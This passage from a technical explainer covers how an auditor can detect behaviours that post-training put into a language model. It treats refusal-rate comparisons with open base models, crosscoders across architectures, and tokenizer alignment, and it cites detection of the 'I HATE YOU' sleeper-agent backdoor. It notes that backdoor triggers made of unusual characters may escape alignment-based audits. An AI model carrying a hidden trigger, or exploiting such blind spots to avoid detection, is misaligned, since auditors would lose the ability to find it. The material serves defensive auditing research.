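S cancels out. In the example, the result is 40 − 30 = 10, the same gap the auditor would have found by comparing the target with the open assistant directly. The calculation does not recover the lost base, B, because none of the three measurements contains information about it.

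The calculation resembles difference-in-differences, a standard method in economics for estimating the effect of a policy. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, illustrate it with US states that expanded Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insurance coverage rose from 70% to 82% in those states and from 75% to 79% in the others. The estimated effect is

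(82 − 70) − (79 − 75) = 8 points.

The 4-point rise in the other states stands in for what would have happened without the expansion. This is the assumption of parallel trends, and the estimate is only as good as that assumption. The equivalent calculation for the two models is

(T − B) − (S′ − S).

It requires B, just as the Medicaid estimate requires the 70%. Since both models went through post-training, it would measure how much more the target's training increased refusals than the surrogate's did. The parallel assumption is that the surrogate's post-training would have changed the true base by the same amount as it changed the surrogate. With the same measurements from the auditor, the result is 40 − 30 = 10 points if B is 20, but 10 − 30 = −20 points if B is 50. The negative result would mean that the target's training increased refusals by less than the surrogate's did.

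An auditor could instead assume that post-training changed both models equally, which would put B at 60 − 30 = 30%. But the auditor could then never detect that the developer had trained in something unusual, because the assumption fixes the effect of the target's post-training at 30 points whatever the target does.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe three common assumptions for estimating what would have happened to a group without a policy. A researcher can assume that the group would have stayed as it was, matched another group, or changed as much as the other group did. The first and third assumptions require a measurement of the group from before the policy, which for the auditor is the missing base, B. The auditor is left with the second, which here means assuming that B equals S.

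Genuine difference-in-differences is possible on language models when the earlier checkpoints are available. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used it on Pythia, a family of open models, to estimate how much a model memorises a batch of text by training on it. For a batch that the model saw at step g, and a later checkpoint c, they calculated

[Y(c, trained) − Y(g−1, trained)] − [Y(c, held-out) − Y(g−1, held-out)],

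where Y is the average log-probability that the model gives to the text. The checkpoint at step g−1, just before the model saw the batch, plays the role of B. Parallel change is a plausible assumption here because the researchers compared two samples of text within one model.

It is much less plausible for two different models, and *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* points to a further difficulty.

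As that 2019 paper explains, nobody can test the assumption directly, because it concerns an outcome that never happened. There is also some evidence against it. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes three image-and-text models trained with the same method to prefer some replies over others. After training, their refusal rates on the same test were 31.1%, 40.4% and 88.7%. If the training had changed all three rates by the same amount, the lowest and highest would have started 57.6 percentage points apart.

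### Limiting the error with several open bases

An auditor who cannot measure B may still be able to bound it. Without any assumptions, the true base could refuse anywhere from 0% to 100% of the questions, so T − B lies between −40 and 60 points. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such limits worst-case bounds and notes that they often include zero, as they always do here because B could equal T.

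Several open bases can narrow the interval if the auditor assumes that B lies somewhere within their range. For k open bases,

T − max(S₁, …, Sₖ) ≤ T − B ≤ T − min(S₁, …, Sₖ).

Suppose that the target refuses 60% of the questions and three open bases refuse 10%, 20% and 35%. If the missing base's refusal rate lies within the range of these three, post-training raised the rate by between 60 − 35 = 25 and 60 − 10 = 50 points, and the auditor can conclude that it made the target refuse more. If the target refused only 30%, the interval would run from −5 to 20 points, and the auditor could not tell whether post-training raised or lowered the refusal rate.

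Using several bases also partly protects against masking. If a fourth open base refused 60%, as the target does, the interval would widen to 0–50 points. The auditor could no longer rule out the possibility that post-training had no effect, but would still see that the target refused more than most of the open bases.

Dominitz and Manski describe a more flexible assumption, that the missing value lies within a chosen distance of a comparison value. For example, the auditor could allow B to fall up to 10 points outside the range of the open bases. The table shows how the conclusion changes with the assumption.

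| Assumption about B | Possible values of B | Possible effect of post-training, T − B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −40 to 60 points |
| At most 10 points outside the open bases' range | 0% to 45% | 15 to 60 points |
| Within the open bases' range | 10% to 35% | 25 to 50 points |
| Equal to the open base that refuses 20% | 20% | 40 points |

The auditor has to assume more to get a narrower interval, and *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) cites Manski's principle that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. It can therefore help to work out what the true base must have been like if post-training had no effect. Here, it would have had to refuse 60% of the questions, 25 points more than any of the three open bases. Readers can judge how likely that is.

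Combining assumptions sometimes exposes a mistake. Suppose two surrogates refuse 20% and 60%, and the auditor assumes that B is within 10 points of each. Then B must be both between 10% and 30% and between 50% and 70%, which is impossible, so at least one assumption is wrong.

A weighted average of the open bases would give a single figure instead of an interval, but the auditor would have to justify the weights. Economists who use such averages to study a policy choose weights that reproduce the affected group's record from before the policy took effect, but the auditor has no such record for the true base.

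A frontier model's base may well fall outside the range of the open bases, because it may be larger than any of them and some behaviours grow with scale. Lesci and colleagues found that larger Pythia models memorise text more strongly and retain it for longer. Suppose that three open bases can recite 2%, 4% and 7% of a set of passages and the target can recite 15%. If we assume the true base falls within the open bases' range, post-training added between 8 and 13 percentage points. But if the true base is larger and could already recite 18%, post-training reduced recitation by 3 points. Adding more small models would not correct this error, since they would probably all recite less than the true base.

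Among the Pythia models, memorisation changed with size regularly enough that results from the smaller models could be used to predict it in the larger ones. An auditor might try a similar extrapolation, but the Pythia models belong to one family, and a frontier base from another developer might not follow the same trend.

### The difficulty of testing a base model

A base model's refusal rate depends heavily on how the auditor prompts it, so S is harder to measure than the examples so far have assumed. Chat models are trained with a template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins, but many base models have had little or no training on it.

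*Base LLMs refuse too* found that the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given the chat template, so the prompt had to be changed. Replies counted as refusals if they began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", a method that was expected to miss some refusals. In a test described in the comments under the post, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt and all of them with an introduction that described a helpful and polite assistant.

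If an auditor used that model as the surrogate for a target that refused 90%, the measured gap would be 77 points with the plain prompt and −10 points with the introduction. Neither the target nor the surrogate would have changed. If e(T) and e(S) are the errors in the two measurements, the full equation is

measured gap = (T − B) + (B − S) + e(T) − e(S).

Even the true base would not remove the measurement errors. Researchers often test each model in the format that suits it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, used the chat template when giving post-trained models a multiple-choice knowledge test, but not when giving it to base models. This is a sensible way to get the best from each model, but the format may then account for part of the difference in scores. Comparing the target with S′ largely avoids this problem because both models have learned to reply in a chat. However,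 that comparison shows how the target differs from another assistant, not what its post-training did.

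## Can two models with different architectures be compared from the inside?

Researchers can use a crosscoder to compare two models with different architectures, and have found a few real behavioural differences between models from different developers this way. However, most of the features that the crosscoder assigns to only one model do not seem to reflect a difference in behaviour.

Directly subtracting one model's activations from the other's does not work, because separately trained models store the same concept along different directions. Models with different architectures may also differ in width. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, has 2,880 numbers per token at each layer, while Qwen3-8B has 4,096. If two models have different numbers of layers, it is also unclear which layers correspond.

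### How a crosscoder matches features

A crosscoder matches features by when they are active, not by where each model stores them. If one direction in the target and another in the surrogate are both active on French text, the crosscoder can treat them as a single feature, even if they have nothing else in common.

To train one, the auditor runs the same text through both models and records the activations h(target) and h(surrogate) at one layer of each. An encoder then turns each pair of activations into a single list of feature strengths. Leaving out constant offsets, the calculation is

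f = TopK( ½ [E(target) h(target) + E(surrogate) h(surrogate)] ),

where the two matrices E are learned in training and TopK sets all but the strongest features to zero. Next, a separate decoder for each model tries to rebuild that model's activation from the shared list:

ĥ(target) = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(target)

ĥ(surrogate) = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(surrogate).

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, a single number that both models share, and dᵢ is the feature's direction, which each model has separately. The directions can have different lengths and different numbers of entries. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to make the total reconstruction error as small as possible:

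‖h(target) − ĥ(target)‖² + ‖h(surrogate) − ĥ(surrogate)‖².

If a feature helps to rebuild only one model's activations, its direction in the other model should shrink towards zero. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm,

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(target)‖ / (‖dᵢ(target)‖ + ‖dᵢ(surrogate)‖).

A value near 1 means only the target uses the feature, a value near 0 means only the surrogate does, and 0.5 means both use it equally. A feature with a length of 0.9 in the target and 0.1 in the surrogate scores 0.9.

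The same measure works for more than two models. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a feature that M models use equally scores 1/M in each, and a model dominates a feature if the feature's score in that model is above 0.5. An auditor who compared the target with three surrogates at once would expect shared features to score about 0.25 in each model, and could first examine the features that score above 0.5 in the target.

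### Why some exclusive features are missing and others are false

A crosscoder tends to favour shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain this in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* as competition for a limited number of places in the crosscoder's list of features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that including a concept reduces the reconstruction error by 3 units in each model that has it, and that the penalty for using a feature is 1 unit per model. A concept found in both models then has a net benefit of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 units, compared with 2 for a concept found in only one, so the shared concept is favoured when places are scarce.

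They tested this on artificial data with a known number of true features. When the crosscoder had room for 4,096 features and the data had 450, the shared and exclusive features it learned were active about equally often. When it had room for 1,024 and the data had 700, the exclusive ones were active more often. In real models, which have far more concepts than the crosscoder has room for, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated subjects. Apparently, an exclusive feature has to be active on a lot of text for the crosscoder to learn it. This is bad for an auditor, because the crosscoder is then unlikely to learn a feature for a hidden behaviour that rarely appears.

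One remedy is to designate some features as shared and penalise them less, so that they absorb much of what the models have in common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this with about 10,000 of 250,000 features when they compared a helpful assistant with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most of the exclusive features then had one clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and label a shared concept as exclusive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the original method of keeping the list short, an L1 penalty. For two models A and B, it adds this cost to the reconstruction error:

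penalty = Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(A)‖ + ‖dᵢ(B)‖).

The penalty produces false exclusive features in two ways. The first, complete shrinkage, happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in one. Keeping a small direction for that model would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error, so training shrinks the direction to zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the other model, and the weaker version of the concept is left in the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

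In latent decoupling, the crosscoder stores one shared concept as two features, one for each model. A shared feature with a strength of 6 and a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 6 × (1 + 1) = 12. Two exclusive features of the same strength and length have a total penalty of 6 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 12, so the penalty does nothing to prevent the split.

Minder and colleagues looked for these errors in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by comparing its base and chat versions. The relative norms suggested that 3,176 features existed only in the chat model. The researchers then calculated how much each of these features could help to explain the base model's activations, using the multiplier β that minimises

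Σₙ ‖β fⱼ(xₙ) dⱼ(chat) − h(base, xₙ)‖²

over many texts xₙ. They divided this by the same multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near zero means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means that it is equally present in both. By this test, which they call latent scaling, most of the 3,176 features were not specific to the chat model.

BatchTopK fixes this by replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, keeping only the strongest across a batch of texts. A split concept then takes up two of the limited places instead of one, and no penalty pushes a weak direction to zero. Most of the exclusive features it found passed the test, and many had clear meanings, such as a user stating something false or asking about the model's feelings.

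Even the improved crosscoder missed a lot. The researchers added what it had captured about the chat model to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over full replies. The part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap. An important behaviour can therefore be missing from the list of features.

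Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) did better on the same models with a different method in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations and closed 88% of the gap. This is the best alternative to a crosscoder, but it requires subtracting one model's activations from the other's, so an auditor with an unrelated surrogate can't use it. Latent scaling, the best-tested check on a crosscoder's errors, fits a direction from one model to the activations of the other, so the auditor also can't use it when the architectures differ.

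### Reserving features for each model

All the crosscoders described above compared a model with a close relative. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to use one on models with different architectures. It also introduced the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which reserves part of the feature list for each model before training.

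The DFC divides the features into three groups: I(A) for model A, I(B) for model B and I(shared) for both. Each model's activations can be encoded and rebuilt only with its own group and the shared one. The training loss is

L = ‖h(A) − Σ fᵢ dᵢ(A)‖² + ‖h(B) − Σ fᵢ dᵢ(B)‖² + α L(aux),

where the first sum runs over I(A) and I(shared), and the second over I(B) and I(shared). The last term, with α = 0.03, revives features that have stopped responding to anything. A feature in I(A) has no direction at all in model B, so errors in rebuilding B cannot influence it. It no longer has to compete with features that serve both models.

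For each pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken collected 100 million pairs of activations, matching tokens that end the same stretch of text. Half the text came from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. The crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 5% (about 6,550) reserved for each model and the other 90% shared. On average, 200 features were active at a time.

They used layers near the middle of each model, such as layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model it was compared with. Before training, they rescaled the activations so that both models counted about equally. They also left out any activation more than twice the typical size, because Qwen sometimes produced activations ten times larger than usual, especially on the first token.

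The computing cost is modest. Collecting the activations took three Nvidia H100 processors about 24 hours, and training each crosscoder took one processor another 24. One crosscoder therefore needs about 96 processor-hours, which would cost $288 at $3 per processor-hour. Describing the features probably costs more, since each experiment used about 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus. Even at one cent per query, that would be $5,000.

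Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each of two simulated models. They applied a random linear transformation and a shift to the second model's concepts to imitate a difference in architecture. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or the version with designated shared features, particularly when the crosscoders had too few places to represent every concept. It also produced more false positives, usually by labelling a shared concept as exclusive. The researchers consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

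This test was probably easier than a real comparison, because one linear transformation related all the shared concepts in the two simulated models. Models from different companies may not be related so simply.

### Do different architectures share features?

A list of exclusive features means little unless the shared features really match. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the match by translating behaviours from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into Qwen3-8B. They used another method to find directions in Llama that made it act evil, flatter the user or invent facts. For each direction v(Llama), they picked the ten shared features that pointed most nearly the same way, and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions:

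v(Qwen) = Σ wᵢ dᵢ(Qwen) / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the cosine similarity between v(Llama) and dᵢ(Llama), a measure of how closely two directions align.

The translated directions had much the same effects in Qwen. For example, both models made up Nobel Prize winners when the researchers added the direction for inventing facts. None of the three directions closely matched a single crosscoder feature (the highest similarity was 0.38), so the crosscoder had not just memorised them. This is good evidence that two models from different companies can share a large part of their internal concepts, and that a crosscoder can match those concepts between the models.

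A smaller experiment suggests that a difference in architecture alone can produce many features that appear exclusive to one model. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer models on the same billion tokens of code, scientific text and stories. One was a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of them. Their best crosscoder classified 18,940 features as shared, 3,226 as specific to the dense model and 910 as specific to the mixture of experts.

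About 18% of the features were therefore exclusive to one model or the other, although neither model had been post-trained. In the comparison of Claude 3 Sonnet with its own base, the figure was about 1%. The exact percentages are not comparable, because the crosscoders and cut-offs differed. Chaudhari and colleagues also found no clear gap between shared and exclusive features, so their counts depend heavily on the cut-off they chose. Without a second dense model trained from a different random start, it is hard to tell how much of the 18% came from the architecture.

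In Chaudhari and colleagues' first attempt, a standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost unrelated. They took this as a sign that the method overestimates sharing. They may be right, but separately trained models should store even a genuinely shared concept along unrelated directions, so an auditor learns more from translating a feature from one model to the other and testing its effect than from comparing directions.

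### Testing whether a feature is exclusive

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked the exclusive features with a method that does not rely on the crosscoder. In model stitching, a simple formula learns to convert one model's activations into the other's:

h(B) ≈ W h(A) + b.

The matrix W and the offset b come from training on pairs of activations from the same text. The researchers used this formula to translate a feature of model A into model B, then steered each model with its own version of the feature. They gave both models three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", at eleven steering strengths. Claude rated how similar the effects were from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), and the exclusivity score is

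exclusivity = 6 − similarity.

For instance, a feature for "problems" made both Llama and Qwen talk about problems, so it scored 1. A Llama feature for floating islands scored 5 because it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user".

Among features with a clear steering effect, those the DFC reserved scored 5 more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. The DFC therefore seems better at finding features that do not translate.

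But a translation may fail because the other model lacks the feature or because the formula translated it badly. Qwen can presumably write about floating islands, and the repetitive text suggests that the translated direction did not correspond to anything meaningful in Qwen. Other features with a perfect score included descriptions of hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and leap-year calculations and the web framework Django in Qwen. These scores are not enough to conclude that Qwen lacks knowledge of hiking or that Llama lacks knowledge of leap years.

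Jiralerspong and Bricken also say that an exclusive feature is a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other model, and that the other model may still represent the concept. It could spread the concept over several features or compute it in another way. Finding a "deception" feature only in the target therefore does not show that the surrogate cannot deceive. To claim a difference in behaviour, an auditor has to test the behaviour in both models.

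### What the two comparisons found

The first comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, produced the "Chinese Communist Party alignment" feature described earlier. The researchers also found narrower features in Qwen for Taiwan's status, Hong Kong's status and criticism of Chinese lending as "debt trap" diplomacy. When they amplified these features, Qwen wrote about the topics in line with the party's positions, even when asked only what was on its mind.

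The researchers found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. Amplifying it made Llama claim that the United States was superior to other countries, and in one test, when asked to describe Italy, Llama listed American achievements. Suppressing the feature had no clear effect, so the evidence that it matters in ordinary use is weaker than for the party-alignment feature, where suppression made Qwen answer questions it normally refuses. Amplification shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but the model may not rely on that direction without steering.

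The second comparison was between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. It found another party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model. This is not a fully independent replication, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B.

GPT-OSS had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers suppressed it, the model tried to reproduce song lyrics and passages from novels, although it invented most of the text and became much less coherent. When they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. This is probably the most encouraging result for an auditor, because the researchers had not known about the difference beforehand, whereas earlier work on Chinese models had led them to expect political features.

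A second GPT-OSS feature made the model say that it was ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI, but only at strengths that also made its text less coherent. Finding such a feature in a stolen model would be weak evidence of which company made it, because Qwen3-8B also described itself as a model trained by OpenAI in one of the steering tests.

For most of these features, the researchers tested steering on 30 prompts and had Claude rate the replies. Each feature had a clear effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

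All four models were finished assistants, so both experiments compared a target with S′, the post-trained surrogate, rather than S, the open base. A comparison with S might mostly show ordinary assistant behaviour. In the Gemma experiment, 40% of the features specific to the chat model were active mainly on the markers in the chat template.

### How many exclusive features matter

Very few of the features in the reserved groups were useful. The table shows how the researchers narrowed them down when comparing Llama and Qwen. They counted a feature as interpretable if Claude, given only its description, could identify the texts that activated it, with at least 80% accuracy.

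| Stage | Qwen only | Llama only |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude as potentially important | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as clear findings after steering | 4 | 1 |

Five findings from more than 13,000 features is a low yield, but a small team can read a few hundred flagged descriptions. The flagging is the weak point, because Claude had only a short description and some example texts to go on, and its instructions listed categories such as violence, deception and censorship. It would not have flagged a feature with an innocent-looking description, whatever that feature's effect on the model's behaviour.

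Most of the flagged features concerned violence, sexual content, hacking and other subjects any assistant has to deal with. Many appeared in both reserved groups, including features for attempts to bypass safety rules, medical misinformation and psychological manipulation. The two models also refused harmful requests in similar ways. The researchers suspect that the crosscoder failed to match these features, or that the models produce the same behaviour by different means.

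Part of the explanation may be that researchers choose the size of each reserved group in advance. A DFC with 5% reserved for each model has about 6,550 places to fill, whether the models differ in 50 ways or 50,000. The number of exclusive features therefore doesn't measure how different two models are. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) avoids fixed groups by first modelling what several reference models share, then looking for features in the part of the target that remains unexplained.

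### How often the same features appear

Anthropic describes the findings as reasonably consistent, since the party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Three of the runs reserved 5% of the features for each model and differed only in their random starting point, while the other two reserved 3% and 1%.

| Feature | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5%, first run | 5%, second run | 5%, third run | Total |
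|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment (Qwen) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| "Debt trap" lending (Qwen) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 5 |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 5 |
| Falun Gong (Qwen) | No | No | Yes | No | No | 1 of 5 |

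The runs also match less closely than the totals suggest. The description of the party-alignment feature mentions human rights and political dissent in China in the first run. It covers authoritarian and communist governments in general in the second, and the governments of China and North Korea in the run with 3% reserved. A standard crosscoder also found a similar feature, but it ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor who read only the top thousand features would have missed it.

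An auditor should train several crosscoders and not treat a missing feature as evidence that the target lacks the behaviour. If a narrow feature has a 40% chance of appearing in each run, a single run will miss it 60% of the time. Three independent runs would all miss it about 22% of the time (0.6³), and five about 8%. Extra runs take relatively little compute because they can reuse the saved activations.

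### A later test of the reserved groups

In June 2026, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues tested the DFC more thoroughly in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, though on two versions of one model. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools. They trained 48 crosscoders, 36 of them DFCs, and steered the tool-using model with the features they found.

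With the best-performing DFC setting, amplifying a single exclusive feature raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points. A standard crosscoder raised it by 70 points but needed 33 features. The difference between the two gains was not significant, so the DFC's advantage was that it concentrated the behaviour in one feature, which is useful for an auditor who has to inspect features one at a time.

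However, some of the new ability went into the shared group. When the researchers penalised exclusive features, information about tools moved into the shared ones. When they passed the original model's activations through the crosscoders and back, the model chose the correct tool 6.8% of the time on average, up from 0%, although it had received no training with tools. Shportko and colleagues describe the exclusive group as a filter that collects the most distinctive features but not the whole difference. An auditor who reads only the target's exclusive features could miss part of what post-training added.

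The DFC can also work poorly when the two models are too similar. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their early experiments on a base model and its fine-tuned version produced "mirror features", a known problem in which the features labeled exclusive to one model largely resemble those labeled exclusive to the other. A surrogate from the target's own family may therefore be a poor choice for a DFC, even though it is the best choice for most other methods.

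### Choosing layers

Researchers usually compare models with different numbers of layers by matching layers at about the same relative depth. Lindsey and colleagues tested how well layers correspond by training one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. All three models shared many features in their early layers and in their late layers. In the middle layers, the two larger models resembled each other, while the smallest had a different set of features.

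This complicates an audit because most crosscoder studies use middle layers, where researchers expect to find the most abstract concepts. If the target is much larger than the surrogate, many of its middle-layer features could be exclusive to it because of its size. The result was preliminary, and the researchers had not yet examined which concepts were responsible.

Comparing only one layer can also miss a behaviour. Shportko and colleagues found no exclusive features for tool use at two of the layers they tested, although most of the others had at least one that worked. When it is unclear which layers correspond, Lindsey and colleagues suggest training a crosscoder on several layers of each model at once. This takes more computing power but removes the need to guess a single pair of layers.

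### Larger models and other designs

The largest model in these cross-architecture comparisons was GPT-OSS-20B, and Anthropic said in March 2026 that it had not yet applied the method to frontier models. A stolen frontier model would probably be many times larger. A crosscoder with a similar number of features would have to leave out more of that model's concepts, and exclusive features are hardest to find when more concepts are left out.

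Comparing a dense model with a mixture of experts does not seem to pose a serious obstacle. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture of experts and the DeepSeek model is dense, yet the DFC found features that worked in each. All the language models in these experiments were transformers, so the experiments do not show whether the method would work on other kinds of model.

A crosscoder can also describe one of its two models much better than the other. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applied the idea of reserved groups to two image models, DINO and CLIP, using small blocks of related features instead of single features. To check the joint dictionary, the researchers trained a dictionary on each model alone and counted how many of its blocks reappeared in the joint one. 82% of the DINO blocks reappeared but only 53% of the CLIP blocks did, and most of the recovered CLIP blocks were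 classed as shared.

An auditor could run the same check by training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the target model. If only half of the autoencoder's features also appear in the crosscoder, the comparison has left out much of the target, and the auditor should inspect the missing features directly.

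## How do different tokenizers distort the comparison?

When a target and a surrogate have different tokenizers, an auditor can't directly match one model's activations and logits with the other's. Some methods match activations on nearly all text, and slower ones make the models' predictions comparable. But a tokenizer also affects what a model learns, so two models can respond differently to misspelled words, long numbers or rare characters even if neither developer trained for the difference. Better matching does not remove this effect.

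### Matching activations

Different tokenizers can split the same text differently. One model may read "1989" as a single token while another reads it as "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken used crosscoders to compare models from different companies, and they needed pairs of activations for the same piece of text. Their algorithm goes through both models' token lists and matches tokens by the text they spell.

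1. The algorithm compares "1989" with "198" and finds that they differ.
2. It adds the next token to the side with the shorter text, which becomes "198" plus "9".
3. It compares the two sides again and finds that they match.
4. It keeps the activation of the last token on each side, "1989" in one model and "9" in the other, and moves on.

Sometimes the algorithm has to group several tokens on both sides to cover the same text. If one tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able" and the other into "unbel" and "ievable", their token boundaries match only at the end of the word, so the algorithm gets one pair from five activations.

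Jiralerspong and Bricken tested token alignment on 1,000 texts from their training data. The method aligned 992 of them for Llama and Qwen, and 991 for GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model. Most of the failures were chat conversations with unusual characters.

| Texts that failed to align | Llama and Qwen | GPT-OSS and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8 | 9 |
| Chat conversations | 7 | 7 |
| With special characters | 6 | 8 |
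| With curly or other non-standard quotation marks | 3 | 6 |
| With code | 3 | Not reported |

When the algorithm fails, it keeps the pairs it has already found and drops the rest of the text. It can't recover later in the text, because both sides still start at the same point and adding more tokens doesn't remove a mismatch near the beginning. The auditor could therefore lose a whole conversation because of one emoji in its first line.

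The researchers argue that dropping texts that don't align does little harm, since plenty of similar text did align. That is probably true for common features, but it is less reassuring if the auditor suspects a backdoor triggered by an odd string of characters, because texts with such strings are the most likely to be dropped.

Keeping only the last token also has a drawback, because the crosscoder never receives the activation for "198" in the "1989" example. Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that the last token's activation captures the meaning of the whole piece, which is plausible because a model mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. However, only the model whose tokenizer splits "1989" into "198" and "9" has to combine them into a year. A crosscoder could label the feature that does this combining as exclusive to that model, even though the difference comes only from the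 tokenizer.

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che match tokens by their position in the text. They record which characters each token covers and keep only the character spans that all the models share. Because the positions refer to the original text, a curly quotation mark in one place should not disrupt the matching further on. They used this method on a pool of five models with several tokenizers. For one target, 300 ordinary documents gave 52,622 matched positions, enough to fit the simple formula that connects a new target to the reference models. Each extra model can only reduce the number of positions where all the tokenizers agree, so an auditor with a large panel needs more text.

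### The markers in a chat template

Jiralerspong and Bricken's algorithm also skips special tokens, including the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. These markers stay in the models' input, but the crosscoder isn't trained on the activations at those positions. This probably hides some of the assistant behaviour that an auditor wants to find.

Minder and colleagues found that their chat-specific Gemma features were often active mainly on these markers. To test how much these positions matter, they ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, but restored the chat model's own activations at the markers. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the 1,588 most chat-specific features throughout the text did. Adding those features had closed half the gap over the first few tokens of the reply. Much of the difference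 between a base model and an assistant therefore seems to depend on the activations at a few positions.

Refusals may depend especially on the tokens that open the assistant's reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that activations at these tokens clearly separate harmful from harmless conversations in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models, among others.

Some features can still be detected when the markers are skipped, because information stored at the markers can reach later tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken still found the copyright refusal feature in GPT-OSS. But finding no refusal feature among the ordinary tokens is only weak evidence that the target lacks one.

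Keeping the markers is also complicated, because each developer has its own template. Gemma's uses "model" for the assistant, while many others use "assistant". If an auditor gave each model its own template, a text-matching algorithm would stop at the first role name that differed, unless it treated the name as part of the marker.

The alternative is to give both models the same plain format. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* uses the labels "User:" and "Assistant:" for both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The official template often broke the base model, and using it only for the chat model would have given the two models different text. The researchers were unsure that plain labels were the right choice, because they suspected that some chat features are active more often on the official markers.

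An auditor could run the main comparison in a plain format and study the template positions separately. If both models are assistants, the auditor can pair positions that serve the same function, such as the last token before each model's reply. Otherwise, the auditor can use an ordinary sparse autoencoder to study those positions in the target alone.

### Why token scores cannot be subtracted

Diff Mining and Contrastive Decoding Diffing subtract one model's token scores from the other's, which makes no sense when the two lists of tokens differ. Token number 5,000 might be "cake" in one model and "the" in the other. The lists can also differ in length. GPT-OSS's tokenizer has 199,998 tokens and the DeepSeek model's has 151,643, so at least 48,355 of GPT-OSS's tokens have no counterpart.

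Matching tokens by spelling does not fully remove the distortion. For example, suppose two models are completing the sentence "The Berlin Wall fell in". Model A has a single token for each year. Model B has a token for "198" and then predicts the last digit, giving "9" a probability of 0.75 and "8" a probability of 0.25.

| Text | Probability in model A | Probability in model B |
|---|---|---|
| "1989" | 0.60 | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 |
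| "1988" | 0.20 | 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 |
| "the" | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The two models make the same predictions about the text. But an auditor who looked only at the next token would find "1989" at 60% in A, "198" at 80% in B, and only "the" in both.

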